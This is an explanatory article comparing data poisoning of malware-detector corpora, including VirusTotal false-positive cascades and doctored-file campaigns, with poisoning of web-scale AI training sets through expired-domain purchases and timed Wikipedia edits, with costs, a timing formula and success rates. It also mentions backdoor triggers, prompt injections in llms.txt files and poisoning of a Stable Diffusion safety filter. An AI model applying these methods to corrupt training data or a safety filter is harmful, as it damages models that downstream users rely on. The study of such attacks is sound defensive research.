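# Poisoning malware collections and poisoning web-scale AI training data: how the two compare

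## How is training data collected for malware detectors and for foundation models?

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to alter what a machine-learning model learns. It is a practical concern wherever developers train on material that strangers can supply, as two industries do on a very large scale. Antivirus vendors train software to sort harmful files from harmless ones. Developers of foundation models (large models that learn from broad data and serve many uses, such as the language models behind chatbots) train mostly on text and images from the public web. Antivirus vendors were handling files from hostile sources long before anyone trained a chatbot, so foundation-model developers may be able to learn from their practices. Whether those practices transfer depends on how each industry gets its data.

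### From an upload to a malware corpus

A typical machine-learning malware detector is a classifier that labels a file malicious or benign based on its features, which are measurements such as its size, its header fields and the operating system functions it uses. Static detectors do this without running the file, so they can act before a program starts. The classifier learns from labelled examples of both kinds. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) put the number needed at tens to hundreds of millions. They say goodware, the harmless software that a detector must learn not to flag, is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of each popular application and the output of different compilers. A vendor's malware corpus is its whole collection of files, both malicious and harmless.

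VirusTotal is the most popular multi-scanner, a service that runs many antivirus engines on one file and shares the results. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, it uses more than 70 scanners and blocklists, and anyone can submit a file through a browser or a script. The submitter and the companies whose engines took part can see the verdicts. The companies use them to improve their products, and premium customers may get the file itself.

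People can examine only a few of these files. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) analysed a year of the service's file feed and counted 328 million scan reports on 235 million files, or about 640,000 files a day. The year ran from December 2020 to December 2021, according to IMDEA Software (2023), the research institute where two of them work. Judging even one program also takes specialist staff and tools, as Severi and colleagues point out.

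The office worker's file therefore reaches vendors with whatever verdicts the engines gave it. A vendor that takes the feed may combine it with a small set of files vetted by its own staff. It then extracts the features, trains the classifier and ships the result to customers. Vendors also have sources other than multi-scanners. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) lists exchange agreements between companies, commercial feeds, and the files that large vendors gather from their customers' machines. Software download sites are another source, mainly of goodware.

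Dataset builders must still reduce the seventy verdicts to one label. The best-known public example is *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs built at the security company Endgame. It labeled a program malicious if more than 40 engines flagged it and benign if none did. (Later work often gives the rule as "at least 40".) Programs with 1 to 40 detections met neither condition. *EMBERSim* (2023), which reuses the dataset's 2018 edition, compared the labels with VirusTotal's detection counts and found them consistent with the threshold, though slightly less clear-cut at low counts.

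Anderson and Roth concede that such a strict rule makes EMBER relatively "easy", because it excludes files on which the engines disagree. The training set covers 300,000 malicious programs, 300,000 benign ones and 300,000 unlabeled ones, and the test set covers another 200,000. The public release includes each program's features and hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents), but not the program itself, because benign software is often copyrighted and VirusTotal prohibits its customers from sharing files.

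For EMBER2024, the successor dataset of 3.2 million files, Joyce and colleagues required only five engines, rather than 40, to flag a file as malware, provided the five had no known ties to one another. Otherwise, an engine that licenses a competitor's technology could count as a second vote for the same verdict. They labelled a file benign only if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and they discarded files that met neither standard. The dataset includes 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that enough engines later recognised as malware. Labels from the first day would have marked all of them as benign.

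Researchers have to infer commercial practice partly from these public rules. ESET (2011), an antivirus company, was already calling the use of multi-scanners to sort test samples "pseudo-validation". VirusTotal's contractual limits also tell customers of its feed that they should not use the engines' verdicts to train models that compete with those engines. A vendor may well weigh other companies' verdicts against its own analysis, or use them in ways that no paper describes. In either case, someone other than the uploader decides the label.

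### From a web page to a pretraining set

Foundation model training starts with pretraining, which uses by far the most data, mostly text or images from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to shape how the model behaves, such as how it answers questions or declines requests. Outsiders can get data into both stages.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, can copy a hobbyist's page about restoring old bicycles without the hobbyist submitting it to anyone. For most open datasets, that crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that records a portion of the web roughly once a month and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered in two weeks. The crawler had never visited 0.7 billion of those addresses before.

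*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI processed crawled pages to train its open language model of the same name. The team started with 104 Common Crawl releases, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Software first extracted the readable text from each page. Simple rules then discarded pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or had no English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of copies, reduced the count to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-identical pages, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a recent altered copy of the bicycle page could displace the original.

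Two classifiers then sort the remaining documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality, and the team samples more heavily from the better tiers. The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from Common Crawl. It draws on 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those collected. The rest of the mix comes from academic papers, GitHub code, mathematical pages and a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

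The Olmo classifier learned to score "quality" from examples, with chat transcripts and reader-friendly explanations labeled as good and a sample of ordinary web text as the contrast. A high score means only that a page resembles the good examples. No step in the sequence checks whether the advice on bicycle brakes is right, or who wrote it and why. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), such pipelines generally rely on the strong assumption that the surface of a document reflects the worth of its content.

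Web data also reaches developers in different forms, which determine when an outsider's change can take effect. Some datasets are only lists of addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LAION-5B, which consists of five billion image addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing copies, so each developer downloads the images later from whoever controls the addresses by then.

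Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its complete English edition twice a month. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text, including any vandalism that was on a page when it was copied. A crawl such as Common Crawl's is also a fixed copy, and Carlini and colleagues put it in the same category. But a Wikipedia snapshot covers a known set of articles, whereas a crawl takes a changing selection of the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who neither knows nor controls which pages the crawler will save, and who can only plant text widely and hope that some of it survives the filters.

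### The vocabulary of poisoning

Graf and colleagues poisoned the training data of small language models. They mixed web text with a small amount of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and then tested which name the models' output favoured. They aimed to create a general bias that any reader who asked about cars might encounter.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. (Security researchers often use the two words interchangeably.) In the attack that Severi and colleagues study, the attacker uploads harmless programs that all carry the same combination of feature values, which serves as the trigger. A detector that trains on enough of these programs learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software, and this learned response is the backdoor. The attacker then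 gives real malware the same combination, and the detector lets it through. On files without the trigger, the detector performs almost exactly as before, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

The same attack is an example of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels and every poisoned item is labelled correctly. The uploaded programs are harmless, so the engines are correct not to flag them. Attackers have little choice but to use this method when labels come from multiple scanners, because they cannot control what dozens of independent engines report.

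The term "clean-label" only partly applies to web data. Someone who replaces a picture in a LAION-style dataset cannot change its caption either, but the caption may now describe the wrong picture, in which case the label is no longer clean. Pretraining text mostly has no labels, since the model learns by predicting each token from those before it.

Poison rate is the share of a training set that is poisoned. In one experiment by Severi and colleagues, 6,000 of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training programs carried a trigger, a poison rate of 1%. The same 6,000 in a corpus of 60 million would be 0.01%. Papers also differ in what they count, so it is easy to compare their rates wrongly. Graf and colleagues define a token poison rate, the fraction of all training tokens that come from planted text, while other figures refer to documents. If a 1,000-word page includes a planted comment of 38 words,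 the whole page counts as one poisoned document, but the comment makes up less than 4% of its words.

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and a planted page in the results can mislead them. This falls outside the definition because the model reads the page as part of its input, as it does the user's question, and its parameters do not change. Removing the page or keeping it out of the results ends the effect from the next search. Training data changes the parameters, so its effects can last after the page is gone and can appear in answers that involve no search.

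A prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the model reading it, can also poison training data. Some sites publish a file named llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found that a few contained prompt injections. These injections take effect when a model reads them, but they are now also in an archive that developers use to build pretraining sets.

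### Hostile files on purpose, hostile pages by accident

Malware detector vendors and foundation model developers both train mostly on material written by strangers. They can read only a small fraction of it and rely on automatic checks to sort the rest.

Malware vendors look for hostile files, and a new piece of malware is useful to them as long as it gets the right label. People who build web corpora have no use for hostile pages and collect them by mistake. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these pages to website owners who resent AI crawlers and serve them mazes of generated nonsense or subtly wrong text and code. They found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, and one page from a maze had also ended up in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

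Data collection for malware detectors differs most from data collection for foundation models when the samples are malicious. The backdoor attack on detectors enters through the benign samples, or goodware. For these, detector vendors and model developers both want ordinary material in bulk from people they do not know.

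## What have outsiders managed to put into malware collections?

The backdoor attack that Severi and colleagues tested in the laboratory lets malware pass as goodware. In most recorded cases outside the laboratory, outsiders instead uploaded harmless files, or legitimate programs with a fragment of malware added, and vendors classified them as malicious. The usual harm was a false positive, in which an antivirus product reports a harmless file as malware and may quarantine it, so the customer can no longer use it.

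The systems that went wrong mostly produced signatures, patterns that an antivirus engine searches for in a file. Vendors generated many of these automatically from files they had labeled malicious. The incidents are therefore direct evidence of what outsiders can get into a collection, but only indirect evidence of what a classifier trained on it would learn.

### Harmless files with a false label

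By October 2009, a German computer magazine had tried this with a single clean file it had made. It asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for the file and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged it, according to *On the way to better testing*, an early 2010 Securelist article by the Kaspersky analyst Magnus Kalkuhl.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version and showed it to journalists visiting Moscow. Its staff created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 over a few days. After ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten falsely labelled files, with up to 14 companies following Kaspersky's lead.

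Kalkuhl blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Magazines preferred cheap tests with enormous sample sets. Testers couldn't verify all the samples by hand, so they counted many files as malware because several engines flagged them. A product lost marks for correctly ignoring a harmless file that had been counted this way, which gave its maker a reason to flag the file too.

Later accounts give different numbers. Reuters counted 10 files in a 2015 story, evidently leaving out the ten without fake detections. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, attributed ten files to the magazine, which seems to merge the two tests. A 2012 forum post attributed to the company's co-founder Eugene Kaspersky, and quoted by a reader in a blog's comments, describes a joint test with the magazine, which it calls Computer Bild, using a couple of dozen dummy programs. Kalkuhl's article is the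 account closest to the events, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) also gave 20 as the number of files in its own test. Most likely, the magazine used one file and Kaspersky used 20, ten of which were falsely labelled.

Kalkuhl did not report how many products flagged the ten files without a fake detection. Those files were the comparison group, so if other vendors flagged them too, copying was not the cause. According to the forum post, nobody flagged them, but the post's authorship and numbers are unconfirmed.

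ESET, a competitor whose product was not among the 14, thought the test proved less than the headlines suggested. Its research team pointed out on the company's blog, WeLiveSecurity, that "up to" 14 was a maximum and that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one company flagged them all, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner, which ESET thought defensible as a short-term measure. A VirusTotal report also shows detections at a single moment, so a vendor may withdraw a hasty detection once an analyst has looked at the file.

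Some of the detections may have had nothing to do with Kaspersky's verdict. Antivirus products use heuristics, which are rules that flag a file for looking unusual. Kalkuhl himself accepted that aggressive heuristics probably explained some cases. The journalist Larry Seltzer reported that at least two products also flagged a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings. Perhaps those products had already been flagging files built with those settings. ESET raised a worse possibility, that the fake detections had prompted vendors to write a rule against everything built that way.

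The two companies soon reconciled. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley agreed that false positives pass from vendor to vendor and distort comparative tests. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operator had never endorsed using the service to validate samples.

An accident that spring produced better evidence than either experiment. In March 2010 the Spanish vendor Panda Security published a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its servers. Panda deliberately flagged its own program as a test signal. On 20 March Kaspersky's engine began identifying it as Bredolab, an unrelated family of real malware. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* lists another 22 engines that flagged the program by the middle of May, some of them from the same company. Of those 22, 14 called it Bredolab.

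Many products gave the program the same wrong family name, and two of them, Fortinet and Quick Heal, even used the same three-letter variant code as Kaspersky. Heuristics can explain why several products would flag a small, unusual program, but they can hardly explain the matching names. Kaspersky had removed its signature by early June.

Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, ran a test in which nobody supplied a false label. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and had said they were clean. The laboratory replied that seven products flagged them. A week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web never had. Sharov was recalling the test more than three years later, the test made his company look good, and he named neither the laboratory nor the products. If his account is accurate, an ordinary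 mistake by a few engines is enough to start a cascade of false detections.

Such a file could cause trouble in a training set today. EMBER would have left out the Panda program as ambiguous, since it had about 25 detections. EMBER2024's looser rule could have included it as malware, because vendors that quietly copy verdicts have no *known* tie.

### Doctored copies of real programs

Nobody depended on the files in these tests. In 2012 somebody began to tamper with software that people used every day.

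In a blog post three years later, *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that his company's laboratory had spent several months receiving slightly altered copies of legitimate programs through VirusTotal and similar channels. The original programs came from the games platform Steam, the Russian internet company Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging service QQ. Someone had inserted pieces of malicious code into the copies, apparently at the points where automated analysis would look. The laboratory's systems judged the copies malicious, which was fair, and stored several dozen of them.

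When the real developers released updates in November 2012, Kaspersky's system found very similar files in its malware database and blocked the genuine programs. The company then changed its detection algorithms, but doctored files kept arriving through 2013. No outsider has confirmed this account, which Eugene Kaspersky published while defending himself against an accusation. His company declined to give Reuters copies of the samples.

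Microsoft's experience is better documented, because two of its researchers presented it at the Virus Bulletin security conference in Berlin in October 2013. On 7 March that year, the company issued detections that wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service program and a small utility as three kinds of malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, the abstract of the talk (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that hundreds of doctored clean files had reached Microsoft's systems the day before.

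The slides for *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describe how the failure happened. The sender took clean programs, added fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware, and submitted the results to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Microsoft's automation treated such a file as malware in disguise and wrote a signature for it. But it took the signature from a part that was still ordinary printer software, so it also matched the genuine program.

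About 300 of these files arrived between 6 March and 12 April. No customer's machine had reported one, so they existed only in the exchange between vendors. Many vendors nevertheless passed them on and wrote signatures for them.

A second wave, of about 2,000 junk files, began on 29 April and was still running at the time of the talk. This time the sender seemed to be probing a weakness in Microsoft's simplest signatures. Those signatures relied on a short checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, which different files can share. One junk file matched the signature for a known trojan. Another had the same checksum as VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program, and Batchelder and Jia recorded an "almost" false positive. They also found fragments of other vendors' patterns in the junk files, put there to provoke detections from engines whose verdicts Microsoft might trust.

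Batchelder and Jia thought both waves were reconnaissance by someone learning which samples vendors accept, how those samples travel and whose judgments are trusted. They feared that in a later stage the sender would pick a victim's clean file and induce a chosen vendor to block it. They searched the previous three months and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also looked for false reports in the data that customers' machines sent back through Tor, and found none.

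Estimates of the volume vary. The slides give a combined figure of thousands of crafted files and suspect reports from customers' machines each month. *Weaponized Antivirus* (2013), a press account of a talk by Batchelder, puts the poisoned files alone at about 10,000 a month through sample sharing. That account survives only as an unsigned repost, so the slides are the safer source. The two waves they describe total roughly 2,300 files, which fits Batchelder's 2015 statement to Reuters that his team had found hundreds of altered files, and eventually thousands.

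Other vendors gave similar accounts. Ondrej Vlcek, then chief operating officer of Avast, told Reuters that his staff had found many doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, AVG's former chief technology officer, recalled waves of bad samples about four times a year for some four years. The last came at the start of 2013, before Microsoft's first wave, and he said the waves stopped once AVG had set up filters. These dates could equally fit several senders with the same idea or the single campaign that people in the industry often describe.

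Leading vendors met privately during the Berlin conference to share what they knew. Eugene Kaspersky writes that they discussed whether another antivirus company was responsible or a powerful malware author was studying the main products to evade them. The meeting produced no breakthrough. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the weakness would exist whoever was exploiting it.

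### The allegation against Kaspersky

On 14 August 2015 Reuters reported that two unnamed former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly causing false positives in antivirus products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals. They said it had done so off and on for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to retaliate against companies that copied his detections. By their account, engineers spent weeks or months studying how a rival's product worked, then added bad code to a common program and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. The two declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

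The company denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives, and called such conduct "unethical, dishonest and illegal". It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public, using useless files that could not have harmed anyone. It also pointed out that it had been a victim in 2012.

Two weeks later, Reuters reported on emails that it said Eugene Kaspersky had written in 2009. In one, dated 23 July, the writer describes a growing wish to "smack" AVG "with their falses". In another, from October, the writer recalls successfully using a similar trick against a Chinese competitor in 2002 and 2003. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies told Reuters that the competitor was Jiangmin, which had copied Kaspersky's detections, including the fake ones. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be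 legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda. Reuters noted that the emails did not confirm an attack on AVG.

Kaspersky had a grievance, and its own public test showed that it understood well how false verdicts spread. The years when AVG received bad samples also match the former employees' account. But many people understood the method after 2010, and a rival vendor or a criminal group could also have used it. Reuters reported that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer attack, the best-documented incident.

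*Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (Schneier, 2015), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, linked to the Reuters story and drew a technical objection. A commenter using the name of the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev called the story impossible as told. The commenter argued that an attacker can doctor a file but can't aim the damage at one company, because each vendor chooses which part of the file to turn into a signature. Microsoft's slides count against the strongest form of this argument, because Batchelder and Jia found files tailored to weaknesses in Microsoft's own automation, though they found no successful attack on a file of the sender's choosing. Sharov, who had no reason to protect his main Russian competitor, also doubted that Kaspersky had attacked other firms deliberately.

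The culprit remains unknown. Reuters cites named sources from several companies for the existence of the doctored files but only anonymous sources for who made them, so the first claim deserves more confidence.

### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

The incident that AI security researchers are most likely to see called poisoning is later and much less substantial. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning" and dates it to 2020. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to a burst of uploads to a multi-scanner. The samples contained equivalent text strings, had the same compile time, and shared between 74% and 98% of their code. Someone had run one piece of ransomware through metame, a public tool that rewrites a program's instructions, to produce many variants.

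According to the ATLAS entry, several vendors began to classify the variants as members of the ransomware family "even though most of them won't run". The entry claims that the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise the family.

The VirusTotal entry contains no measurement of any model, before or after the poisoning. It names no product that missed real ransomware or blocked a harmless program, and it gives no count of the files that entered anyone's training set. By contrast, MITRE's entry on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to repeat abuse in 2016, covers both the poisoned data and the result, which was that Tay directed offensive language at people who had done nothing to provoke it.

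Its drafting history supports the same conclusion. An early draft, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, described the actor as poisoning the models themselves and gave "None" as its source. On 3 December 2020, keithmanville (2020), in *added VirusTotal case-study*, committed a version to the project's files that instead described a poisoned dataset and credited Christiaan Beek of McAfee. The official entry still lists no references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a separate database of AI failures, repeats the ATLAS text and credits the same McAfee team, so it isn't independent evidence.

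These files may not even be mislabelled. A broken copy of ransomware still contains ransomware code, which is what a static detector examines, so a vendor could defend the label, although a vendor that wanted only working malware in its corpus would call it wrong. Hundreds of near-copies might lead a classifier to give one family too much weight or to learn the quirks of the rewriting tool, but it is unclear whether either happened. The only effect McAfee certainly saw was on its statistics, because a single actor with a free tool had made a ransomware family seem more active than it was.

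Lan, Demetrio and colleagues demonstrated the missing step, from false verdicts to a damaged classifier, in the laboratory. They planted small malicious patterns in harmless apps so that antivirus engines mislabelled the apps, and those labels could poison a model trained on them.

### How the verdicts spread

Getting a file into a vendor's corpus was easy in every case. The magazine and whoever mutated the ransomware simply uploaded their files, and the sender who attacked Microsoft also used Tor as a precaution. The files' effect after that depended on how much vendors trusted one another.

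Trust between vendors does not fully explain these false positives. Kaspersky's trouble in 2012 and Microsoft's in 2013 both involved automation that could not separate the malicious fragment from the legitimate program around it, and a vendor working alone could have made that mistake. Copying then spread the error to at least one other vendor. Batchelder and Jia record that one of Microsoft's partners had a false positive because it had copied the faulty signature. In the tests with harmless files there was no malicious fragment to find, so a vendor that copied another's verdict had little evidence beyond that verdict.

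Two of the crafted files reached the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a German institute that compares antivirus products. Its head, Andreas Marx, found that vendors had given the files to services that pool samples, which had then passed them to testers and other vendors. AV-Test checked its samples but ultimately relied on the vendors who supplied them. A product that correctly ignored the two files would have lost marks unless the tester caught the error. Kalkuhl had complained about this incentive three years earlier.

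## How do expired domains and timed edits let an outsider change a web dataset?

A vendor that stores a file in its malware corpus keeps the same bytes for as long as it likes. Some image datasets, such as LAION-5B, list addresses instead of storing the pictures, so whoever controls an address can change the picture long after the dataset's maintainer chose it. Wikipedia's snapshots are fixed copies, but an outsider who knows when a page will be copied can alter it shortly beforehand.

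Carlini and colleagues worked out both attacks in a 2023 paper accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker who could already modify the training set. Carlini's team asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could do so. Their attacker can read the published list of addresses but cannot add or remove entries or rewrite captions. They also assume that the people who maintain the dataset and write the download software are honest.

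### A new picture under an old caption

Suppose a small orchard has a photograph of an apple on its website. A dataset maintainer's software finds the photograph, takes a caption from the page, and adds the photograph's address and caption to a list that the maintainer publishes. Two years later the orchard closes, and nobody renews its domain name, the part of the address that identifies the site. Once the registration expires, a stranger can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the new picture with the caption about apples.

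Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later downloader see different content at the same address. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, but copies made before the purchase stay clean. Outside machine learning, attackers have bought lapsed domains to take over email addresses and to serve malware through scripts that other websites still loaded.

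To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, the team used computers in two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale, and they left out domains that a speculator already owned. They ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed images per dollar.

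At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of image addresses. That is about 41,000 of LAION-400M's 408 million images, or 75,000 of COYO-700M's 747 million. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in seven of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
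|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the range for $1,000 as 0.02% to 0.79%, perhaps from an earlier set of prices.) The two oldest datasets in the table, both collections of celebrity faces, have the largest expired shares because their domains have had the most time to lapse. But they are much smaller than LAION-2B-en, where 0.01% is more than 230,000 images, while 0.61% of FaceScrub is about 600.

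A newly released list is vulnerable too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, and found that expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already covered 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the earliest domains had expired before they released the list.

### Who was still downloading?

The attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten datasets, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests to them.

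The team's domains received about 15 million requests a month, and the team had to separate dataset downloads from other traffic, such as web crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for that dataset. A search engine's crawler would normally fail one of these tests. For CC-3M, the two conditions reduced the count from 2,401 visiting IP addresses a month to 64.

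Carlini and colleagues observed more than 800 downloads, all of which they could have poisoned. They count these over six months but also write that the server ran for twelve, so the monthly rate is uncertain. There is good evidence that these were dataset downloads. Many visitors requested images in the exact random order of the published list, and 77% of the traffic carried the default browser label of img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading the images on such lists.

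The count is probably too low because it misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or fetched only part of a list. People rarely download the billion-image lists whole; they use them as a source for smaller sets such as LAION-Aesthetics. But each download is only an opportunity for poisoning, and the team did not identify the downloaders, so a student's experiment counts the same as a company's training run.

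### A test on one image model

Controlling some of a dataset's images matters only if a model learns something from them. Earlier poisoning experiments on this kind of model used datasets of about three million images and let the attacker write the captions too. Carlini and colleagues tested a much larger dataset in which the attacker could not change the captions.

They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of a model that learns to match images with text. The model turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for a matching pair close together. To classify a new image, the model picks the label whose list is closest to the image's.

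The team chose ten ordinary labels, including "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available for purchase. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with a single unrelated picture. After training, the model gave the unrelated picture the false label in six of the ten cases.

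The second test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter compares an image with a list of sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts, using the same kind of numbers. For each of ten harmless pictures, the team replaced 1,000 images that LAION's index marked as unsafe. The filter then flagged more than 90% of the harmless pictures according to one part of the paper, and 90%, or nine of the ten, according to another.

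The domains needed for each of the two aims would have cost no more than $1,000. The attacker doesn't have to change any captions, because the list shows which addresses already have useful ones. But an attacker who needs 1,000 captions about apples must buy the domains that have them, even if images on other domains are cheaper.

The result is narrower than the headline percentages suggest. Because training is expensive, the team planted all the replacements at once and tested 20 pictures on a single trained model. The replacements came to about 20,000 images, or roughly 0.005% of the dataset. Each success also concerned only one particular picture. The model could still recognise apples in general, and the test does not show that an attacker could have removed that ability at this price.

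### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

An attacker who buys a domain controls it for as long as the registration lasts. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment is unlikely to be on the page when a dataset builder copies it.

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live pages, so dataset builders use its snapshots, known as dumps. A dump keeps any edit that was on the page when it was copied, even if a volunteer removes the edit from the live article a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call exploiting this delay frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker edits the page just before it is copied and before moderators can undo the change.

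When they studied the process, dumps of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several copying jobs ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in order of their identification numbers. The whole operation took nearly a day, so two articles could have copying times many hours apart. But the pace hardly changed from one dump to the next, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published the progress of each dump live. If a job had reached the article on bicycle brakes nine hours after the last dump began, it would probably reach it about nine hours after the next one began. As a formula:

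*expected copying time = start of this dump + (copying time in the last dump − start of the last dump)*

A dump doesn't record when the program copied each article, so the team inferred it from Wikipedia's exact edit times. If a dump includes an article's 8:40 edit but not its next one, at 11:00, the program copied the article between those times. Neighbouring articles narrow this interval because each job copies the articles in its block in order. If an earlier article in the block includes an edit from 9:05, the job must have reached the later article after 9:05. The team fitted a straight line through these intervals to estimate when each article in the past dump was copied, with a maximum error that averaged 27 minutes. Projecting that time onto the next dump was accurate to within about 30 minutes in most cases, so an attacker could expect to be within about an hour of the true time.

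### Too early or too late

With that much uncertainty, the attacker may make the edit too late for the copy to include it, or so early that volunteers have time to remove it before the copy is made.

To estimate how much time an attacker would have, the team searched English Wikipedia edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments containing words such as "revert". They assumed that each of these edits undid the one just before it. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but roughly 32% took more than an hour. The team admits that the method is crude. It misses reversions without such a comment, and it underestimates the time when the bad edit was an older one.

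They then estimated the chance of success for edits made at a fixed interval, *a*, before or after each article's predicted copying time:

*A(a) = the average, over all articles, of (1 − p) × L*

Here *p* is the chance that someone reverts the edit before the latest time the program could have copied the article. *L* is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest such time, and 0 if it comes after. Both definitions tend to underestimate the attacker's success. If the program copied an article sometime between 9:00 and 10:00, an edit at 9:10 counts as a failure, although it may well have been in time. An edit at 8:50 counts as a success only if nobody reverts it before 10:00.

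At the best value of *a*, the average was 6.5%. Carlini and colleagues describe this as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison if there were no other defences. As a success rate, it means that an attacker who made one edit to each of 1,000 typical articles could expect about 65 of those edits to end up in the dump.

Nobody could edit all of Wikipedia in this way, because the site limits how fast an account can edit and bans the internet addresses of vandals. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" says that these measures would probably keep an attacker below 6.5%. The estimate also uses the best value of *a*, chosen with hindsight, though the paper expects that an attacker with more past data could come close to it. The estimate may be too low for someone who targets only a few articles, because it allows one attempt per article. That person could repeat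 an edit after each reversion, and volunteers would have to revert it in time on every attempt.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" repeats the analysis for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia. The estimated poisoning rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. A smaller edition takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so its copying times are easier to predict. Some very small editions, such as the Slovak and Slovenian, got low rates because their articles have so few edits that the intervals are wide, and the formula treats a wide interval as a disadvantage to the attacker. Those low rates are therefore weak evidence of safety. According to the paper, limits and bans make rates as high as 25% unlikely in practice, but datasets in other languages tend to rely on Wikipedia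 more heavily than English ones do.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites the 6.5% figure as evidence that an outsider can alter pretraining data, then tests an attacker who controls a much smaller share, about 0.1%.

### No sign of use

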